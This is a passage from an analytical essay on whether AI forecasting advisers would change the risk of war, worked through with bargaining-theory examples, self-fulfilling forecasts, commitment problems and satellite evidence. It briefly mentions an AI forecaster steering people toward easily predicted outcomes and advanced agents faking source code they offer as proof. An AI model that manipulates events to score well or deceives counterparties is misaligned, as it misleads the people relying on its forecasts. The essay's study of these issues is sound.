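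Honest conditional forecasts are harder to reward, however. Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual scoring rules, which give honest forecasters the best average score when forecasts don't affect what happens, are not guaranteed to do so when people act on conditional forecasts. One reason is that a forecaster may be able to score better by steering people towards the response whose results are easiest to predict.

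Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that an analyst who may randomise can make well-calibrated forecasts even when a small change in the forecast abruptly changes the reaction to it. In the example of the leader who hates to look weak, the analyst could toss a coin and publish either 49% or 51%. B would then surrender about half the time, which matches the forecasts, but a rival who read them would learn almost nothing about what B would do in a given case. Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass very demanding tests of calibration while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

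Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if published. Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers avoiding a busy road, from people who do the same, such as depositors in a bank run. Soldiers are often more like the depositors, because a soldier who expects the rest of the unit to run has good reason to run first. Suppose an army has a 90% chance of holding if the published forecast is above 50% and a 10% chance otherwise. A forecast of either 90% or 10% would be correct if published, so by choosing between them the analyst also decides whether the army is likely to hold.

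*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that an AI forecaster in this position would in effect choose the future, and might choose one because it was easy to predict. It could do this only if people paid attention to the forecast. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that a prediction market can change events only if its price becomes common knowledge, so that people act on it because they expect others to. A classified forecast would not affect soldiers in this way.

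Governments normally keep their forecasts of an enemy's resolve secret, which avoids much of the problem, but A's behaviour may still reveal what it thinks. B's leader may infer from a very large demand that A considers B weak, and may be insulted enough to fight. But A needs to know how likely B is to refuse a particular demand. That forecast is conditional on the demand being made, so a correct estimate already includes the effect of any offence the demand would cause.

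Forecasts of material power can also defeat themselves, since a government that reads that its air defences would fail can buy better ones. That reaction is much slower, because building an air-defence system takes years, while a leader can decide in an afternoon to fight on. Grofman (1974), in *Rational choice models and self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies*, argued that a model can include people's reactions to forecasts and still predict what individuals will do, in terms of probabilities. That seems right as long as those reactions are themselves reasonably predictable.

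### When neither side knows B's resolve

If B's leader has not decided how much cost to bear, or doesn't know, then B has no secret to keep from A about its resolve. In the earlier ultimatum game, only B knew its cost, which was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.3, and the risk of war was one in three.

Suppose instead that B knows no more about its cost than A does. B would win with probability 0.4 and its average cost is 0.15, so it values war at $0.4 - 0.15 = 0.25$. A can demand 0.75 of the prize, B will accept the remaining 0.25, and there is no war. Both sides are now as uncertain about B's resolve as A was before, so the risk of war in the original game came from B knowing something that A did not.

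When neither side knows B's cost, A gets 0.75, compared with an average of 0.633 when B knows it. B gets 0.25 instead of 0.317. B would therefore prefer to learn its cost before negotiating, even though this creates a risk of war.

A and B would both do better if they could make a binding agreement before B found out. A split of 0.67 to A and 0.33 to B would give each side more than it would get on average if B found out first.

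This may seem to conflict with Sorokin and Winter's finding that self-knowledge makes peace more likely, but neither side in their model can make an offer. Peace requires one side to give way, and self-knowledge helps the side with less to gain do so early. In the ultimatum game, A can make an offer that satisfies an average B, and B accepts it as long as it thinks of itself as average.

B may soon change its mind. Suppose it accepts 0.25, and a year later its leader finds that the public is much readier for war than anyone had thought, or decides that the country will bear whatever it has to. If B's cost turns out to be 0.05, war is worth 0.35 to it, so it will want to reopen the deal. The same is true whenever its cost is below 0.15, which happens half the time.

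A then has the original problem again, because every B would claim to have discovered that it was resolved. The chance of war is one in two if A refuses to change the terms, and one in three if it makes its best new demand, 0.7. A could have prevented this by making the safe demand of 0.6 at the start.

This is a commitment problem. At the time of the deal, B might promise not to reopen it in return for slightly better terms, but nobody could enforce the promise. A perfect forecast of B's resolve would solve the problem, because A could offer terms that B would still accept later. But if B's leader has not decided and could still choose either way, no such forecast exists, and the two sides need some way to make the agreement last.

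North Vietnam accepted the partition of the country in 1954 and was fighting to undo it within a few years. Its leaders had expected to win the national elections promised for 1956, which never took place. The case shows how a settlement can collapse, but not that the leaders had discovered a resolve they did not know they had.

Control of the land can sometimes protect the deal. If holding its share of the territory raised A's chance of winning a later war from 0.6 to 0.75, war would be worth at most 0.25 to B, and even the most resolved B would gain nothing by reopening the agreement. But A might then want to reopen it. If B still did not know its own cost of war, it would now value war at only 0.10, so A could demand 0.90 instead of 0.75. B might refuse the original deal if it foresaw this.

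## What better forecasts would do to the risk of war

AI advisers will probably be able to judge material power reliably before they can judge resolve, because there is more evidence about power. Suppose the advisers of two rival governments agree that A would win a war with probability 0.6, and both governments believe them. This would prevent wars caused by hidden strength or by different theories of how battles go, but A would still not know how much B minds fighting. In the earlier ultimatum game, that uncertainty alone led to a one-in-three chance of war.

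The advisers can agree on $p$ without knowing who will win. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that adversaries in war learn to avoid being predictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant portion of the time. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on misleading the Allies about the main attack. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the German army. A better adviser might have found the option with the best odds, but its outcome would still have been uncertain.

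### How exactly A needs to know B's cost

Suppose B's cost of war is equally likely to be anywhere between a lowest value $l$ and a highest value $h$. B will certainly accept any demand up to $0.6 + l$. If A is willing to take some risk, its best demand is

$$x = 0.6 + \frac{h - c_A}{2}$$

and if this comes out below the safe demand, A makes the safe demand instead. In the original game, B's cost was between 0 and 0.3 and A's cost was 0.1, so A demanded 0.7.

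Now suppose an adviser halves the range of B's possible costs, to between 0.075 and 0.225, while the average stays at 0.15. The formula gives a demand of 0.6625, but even the most resolved B would accept 0.675, so A demands 0.675 and there is no risk of war.

If A's own cost is only 0.02, the same forecast reduces the risk of war but does not eliminate it. Without the forecast, A would demand 0.74 and run a 47% risk of war. With it, A demands 0.7025, and B fights if its cost is below 0.1025, which happens about 18% of the time.

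In general, A makes the safe demand when the range of B's possible costs is no wider than the two sides' combined cost of war if B is the most resolved type. A slightly larger demand would gain A a little from every type that accepted it, but would lose A that whole combined cost whenever B fought. Forecasts of resolve therefore need to be most accurate when the costs of war are low. If the adviser's best estimate of B's cost is 0.15, A still makes the safe demand with a margin of error of up to 0.083 either way when A's cost is 0.1, but only up to 0.057 when A's cost is 0.02. If the average cost is 0.03 for each side, the margin has to be 0.02 or less.

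The same rule applies when A is uncertain about B's strength, but it is easier to satisfy. With costs of 0.1 for A and 0.15 for B, A can misjudge its chance of winning by up to 0.125 in either direction and still make a safe demand. Even the strongest B loses 0.15 by fighting, whereas the most resolved B may lose almost nothing.

The risk of war also depends on where B's cost falls in the range. Suppose the adviser can tell only whether it is in the lower or upper half of the original range. If it is in the upper half, A demands 0.75 and B always accepts. If it is in the lower half, A demands 0.625 and the risk of war is one in six. The average risk is one in twelve, all of it from cases in the lower half, where B is more resolved.

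### Forecasts that make things worse

An adviser that gives a best estimate without a margin of error can be worse than no adviser. Suppose B's cost is between 0.075 and 0.225, but the adviser reports only 0.15 and A treats this as certain. A then demands 0.75, and B fights half the time. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, warn that people tend to trust and follow computer output, and that this could affect leaders who use AI systems to decide whether to go to war. They also note that companies have reportedly tested such systems for predicting adversaries' military aggression.

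Even an adviser that is honest about its errors can cause more wars by making a government bolder. In the earlier example of A and its 200 possible targets, A demands land whenever it thinks the chance of a fight is below 60%. Without a secret source, A makes demands only of the 100 rivals that care little about the land, and 25 of them fight. With a source that is right 80% of the time, A also makes 35 demands of rivals that care a great deal, and the number of fights rises to 40. With a source that is right 90% of the time, the number of fights falls to 10.

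With the 80% source, A is confident enough to challenge rivals it would otherwise have left alone, but it can't reliably tell which of them will back down. A government that bought a steadily improving forecaster might therefore get into more wars for some years before it got into fewer. This depends on the numbers, particularly how many rivals A would have avoided without the source.

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about strength in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*. They write that a better understanding of the environment can encourage adventurism by making a government more confident that it can win. In bargaining theory, such confidence is dangerous mainly when the rival does not share the government's assessment.

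### Paying to learn about yourself

Governments also use forecasts to learn about themselves. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) gives the example of the 1999 Zapad exercises, which Russia held partly to work out how aggressive its foreign policy should be. American administrations also privately tried to gauge the domestic political costs of war before the 1991 and 2003 wars with Iraq.

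In their model, B does not know its own strength at first but can pay to find out. A then makes an offer without knowing whether B has paid. Suppose, as in the earlier game with unknown strength, that A's chance of winning is between 0.45 and 0.75, and that war would cost A 0.1 and B 0.15. The risk of war then depends on the cost of learning.

| Price of learning, as a share of the prize | How often B learns its strength | Share A offers B | Risk of war |
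|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | Always | 0.35 | 17% |
| 0.015 | 87% | 0.31 | 28% |
| 0.035 | 76% | 0.26 | 37% |
| 0.04 | Never | 0.25 | 0 |

If learning about its army costs too much, B assumes it is average and accepts 0.25, which is what war is worth to it on average. But that offer also gives B the strongest reason to learn, because B is then indifferent between accepting and fighting, and any good news about its army would make it fight. If A is sure that B has learned, A does better to offer 0.35, but that offer gives B little reason to pay for the information.

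At prices in between, A cannot be sure whether B has learned. As the price rises, B learns less often, which would reduce the risk of war if A's offer stayed the same. But A also offers less, which raises the risk by more than B's reduced learning lowers it. The risk keeps rising until the price reaches 0.0375, where B stops learning and the risk drops to zero.

If AI made it gradually cheaper for governments to assess their own armies, this model suggests that the risk of war would first jump and then decline, though not back to zero. B's assessment is private, so A would still be uncertain about B's army even if B could assess it for free. If A could buy the same assessment, that uncertainty would disappear and there would be no war in this model.

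The risk of war rises much less when B is learning about its own cost. With the same numbers, the risk is 33% when learning is free and never exceeds 37.5%. Gibilisco and colleagues also found that B learns less often when the unknown is strength, because A's offer then depends more on whether A thinks B has learned.

Gibilisco and colleagues also describe a case in which more uncertainty can reduce the risk of war. If A is very uncertain about B, it may make a low offer meant for a B that knows its own type. An average B that has not learned its type would reject this offer, but some Bs that have learned theirs would be better off accepting. Greater uncertainty gives B more reason to learn its type, which can lead it to accept.

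This requires the unknown to be largely B's cost, and it seems unlikely to matter much. When cost is the only unknown, the condition on uncertainty can hold only if some types of B would benefit from fighting itself by more than the war would cost A. A and those types of B then have no settlement that both prefer to war, so the case falls outside the simple model, where fighting costs both sides something. When the unknown is strength, Gibilisco and colleagues find that more uncertainty never reduces the risk of war. They cite Tchaouchev's study of fifteenth-century gunpowder artillery, which found that early uncertainty about cannons fuelled conflict and that seeing them used in battle later reduced it.

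### When only one side has the forecaster

Suppose A has a perfect forecaster of resolve and B has none. A demands the most that B will accept without fighting, so there is no war. A's average share rises from 0.633 to 0.75, and B's falls from 0.317 to 0.25, which is what war would have been worth to B. B is worse off on average than when it faced a one-in-three chance of war, because A now keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting.

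If only B has a forecaster, and learns A's cost from it, the risk of war stays at one in three as long as A makes the demands, because A still doesn't know what B would accept. If B could make the offers instead, it would offer A 0.5 and keep the other half, and A would accept. A forecast of resolve therefore prevents war only when it reaches the side that decides how much to ask for.

A state's forecaster would probably be most useful against weak states, which may be less able to hide what they are doing or to vary it unpredictably. War between a great power and a small one would then be less likely to result from a misjudgement, but the great power might also be able to attack with fewer losses. Two great powers with similar forecasters would both adapt, so their uncertainty about each other might not fall much.

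### What a reluctant government could do

The governments least willing to fight have the most to lose from accurate forecasts of resolve. If B's cost of fighting is 0.25 and A does not know this, A demands 0.7 of the prize and B gets 0.3. If A finds out, it demands 0.85 and B gets 0.15. B would therefore give up as much as 0.15 of the prize to keep A from finding out.

B could hide the evidence. But if resolved governments opened their records to get better terms, A would take B's secrecy as a sign of reluctance, unless B could plausibly claim to be protecting its war plans.

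B could also raise the minimum it will accept, which changes what A's forecaster finds. Suppose B's leader publicly promises never to accept less than 0.35 of the prize, and breaking that promise would lower B's payoff by 0.2. Accepting an offer of 0.3 would then be worth only 0.1 to B, less than the 0.15 it would get from war. A's forecaster correctly predicts that B will fight if offered less than 0.35, and A gives it 0.35, since war would leave A with only 0.5. A good forecaster makes this easier for B because A can be sure that the promise is binding.

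Suppose that, at about the same time as B makes its promise, A binds itself in a similar way never to accept less than 0.7. The two sides now need 1.05 between them, which is more than there is to divide, so they fight even though each can forecast the other perfectly. If one side had committed first and the other had seen it in time, the second would have given way. Better forecasts of resolve could therefore prevent wars of misjudgement but lead each side to rush to commit first, which can also end in war.

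The third possibility is for B's leader to hand the decision to a general, or an automatic system, that would behave as if B's cost were only 0.05. A would then demand 0.65 instead of 0.85. Erskine and Miller consider automated self-defence one of the two main ways AI could affect decisions to go to war. For delegation to help B in bargaining, A would have to see that B had handed over the decision and believe that B could not take it back. A would then have to forecast the system's behaviour instead of the leader's. That might be easier if B let A inspect the system, but if the system went wrong, B would be in a war worth only 0.15 to it.

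A government that is weaker than its rival thinks can also hide its weakness, but it cannot make its army stronger by promising something.

### What satellites did

Reconnaissance satellites are the best historical comparison, because they let governments see much more of each other fairly suddenly. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) studied high-casualty militarised disputes between pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. A pair was significantly less likely to have such a dispute if either the potential attacker or the potential target had these satellites. The effect was strongest when both did.

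Writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Early and Gartzke report that the result held when they accounted for material power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. A limited test also suggested that commercial satellite images, which became widely available around 2000, reduced the risk of aggression. These images have since spread much further. Robert Wilson (2021) cites a 2018 US Air Force count of 666 reconnaissance and remote-sensing satellites belonging to 38 countries. The number of non-American satellites had roughly tripled in a decade.

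Countries do not get satellites at random, so the pattern could have other causes. For example, most of the first countries to launch them also had nuclear weapons, which could explain why rivals avoided serious fights with them.

Early and Gartzke think that satellites prevent wars mainly by making surprise attacks harder. This concerns material power, because an army's position and plans affect its chance of winning. But removing surprise can prevent a war even when neither side is uncertain about anything. Suppose that attacking without warning adds 0.15 to the attacker's chance of winning. If A can strike first, war is worth $0.75 - 0.1 = 0.65$ to it. If B can strike first, war is worth $0.55 - 0.15 = 0.40$ to B. These values add up to 1.05, but there is only 1 to divide, so no settlement is safe from a surprise attack, even though both sides know all the numbers. If satellites remove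 the advantage of surprise, the total falls to 0.75.

The study is therefore clearer evidence that satellites are associated with fewer serious disputes than that knowing more about a rival prevents war. Satellites may also have been useful for attack. Aaron Bateman of George Washington University used newly declassified documents to show that American satellites were part of a Pentagon effort to gain an edge over the Soviet Union, according to the Elliott School's *Hunting the Red Bear* (2024). Early and Gartzke answer this sort of objection by arguing that everyone knows satellites help an attacker, so the advantage affects diplomacy rather than war.

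Satellites do little to reveal resolve. In January 2022, as Russian troops gathered on Ukraine's border, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority, a politics site, that satellites could show the "what" of international affairs but not the "why". They thought Putin might hesitate because he lacked surprise and would need a large invasion. Everyone could see the build-up, and Russia did not deny it. Russian officials used the prospect of an attack to make demands of NATO, and many observers suspected Putin was bluffing, as Early and Gartzke recalled in 360info after the invasion. The American and British governments predicted the details of some attacks so well that Russian commanders had to change their plans.

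The images had shown only how many troops Russia had and where they were, and an AI adviser that was merely better at reading such images would have the same limits.

### New secrets for old

Better forecasting would not necessarily reduce private information. If it made existing secrets easier to guess, governments would have a reason to create new ones, because a government gets worse terms in bargaining when its rivals can easily work out what it is hiding. When satellites exposed their bases, for example, governments could still keep secrets underground or in computer networks.

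The argument is strongest for uncertainty about material power. Meirowitz and Sartori showed that governments may create uncertainty about their arms even when there is none at first, and a decision to buy weapons is easy to keep secret if the weapons are small or consist of software. Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI could greatly increase this uncertainty, because a government might make an important military discovery, such as sensors that could find submarines, inside a small data centre that outsiders could not observe. A rival might not know that the balance of power had changed.

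Pruet and colleagues also think that AI could make other secrets much harder to keep. They distinguish technological secrets, about the physical world, from social secrets, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans. At the extreme, an AI system might work out roughly what ministers had said in private without any spying or leaks. They present this possibility as an open question, and the record of AI forecasts about Iran does not suggest that anyone is close to it.

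If laboratories stay secret while cabinet deliberations become easier to read, AI could make power harder to estimate than resolve. Governments might know fairly well what losses a rival would accept but have little idea of what it could do to them. Fey and Ramsay's theorems suggest that this would be a change for the worse, because some procedure could always keep the peace when only costs are secret, but there may be none when strength is secret.

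A government would find it harder to create new secrets about its resolve, because it has to prepare its people for what it will ask them to bear. Delaying a decision or leaving it to chance, as in the example of the islands, makes the government's choice uncertain but gives it no private information until it decides.

### Would perfectly rational rivals ever fight?

People who think about very advanced AI systems disagree about whether two of them would ever go to war. Some argue that they wouldn't, because war wastes resources and happens only when the two sides disagree about who would win, which means at least one of them is mistaken. On this view, sufficiently rational rivals would correct their mistakes, agree on the likely outcome, and divide what they would have fought over according to each side's chance of winning. In the usual example, A has a 60% chance of winning, so A takes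 0.6 and B takes 0.4.

Fearon points out that rivals may have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, and being clever does not remove that problem. An agent could offer its source code as proof, but it could also fake the code, and a more advanced agent would be better at faking it.

The first argument is about strength, and it works only if agreement on the outcome is enough to prevent war. In the ultimatum game, A and B agreed about $p$ and still fought a third of the time. Dividing the prize at 0.6 and 0.4 would have kept the peace, but A did better on average by demanding 0.7. A rational A would therefore not propose that division unless it was already bound to the rule or faced a B that could refuse to bargain on any other basis.

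Suppose A claims to have a secret advantage and wants a larger share, but explaining the advantage would destroy it. Defenders of the first view answer that B could propose a way to check the claim and commit in advance to giving A more if the check confirms it. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved something close to this, and it works if both sides can make binding commitments and limit what the check reveals. Critics object that A gives something away just by admitting that it has an advantage, and that rivals who distrust each other enough to fight may distrust each other too much to set up the check. These objections show that rationality alone does not provide a check, though they do not show that one is impossible.

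Another proposal is for the rivals to fight a small or simulated war and accept the result as binding. A war over a hundredth of the territory would cost about a hundredth as much. It would also reduce uncertainty about strength, since the winner would probably have won the large war too. It would reveal almost nothing about resolve, because even a very reluctant B would be willing to fight a war that small. And a resolved B that lost would still prefer a full-scale war to handing over the whole prize, so it would go back on the agreement unless something prevented it.

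Agents that could read each other's code might also solve the problem of resolve. Suppose A could bind itself to give B 0.08 more than B expected from war, provided B first opened its code to show its cost of war. On average, B would get 0.33 and A 0.67, compared with 0.317 and 0.633 without the arrangement. The types of B with costs below 0.18 would open their code at once, because they would get more than their previous 0.3. The others would follow by the same unravelling as in the earlier inspections example, because A would demand more and more from any type that still refused. There would be no war, but the type with the highest cost would get 0.18 instead of 0.3.
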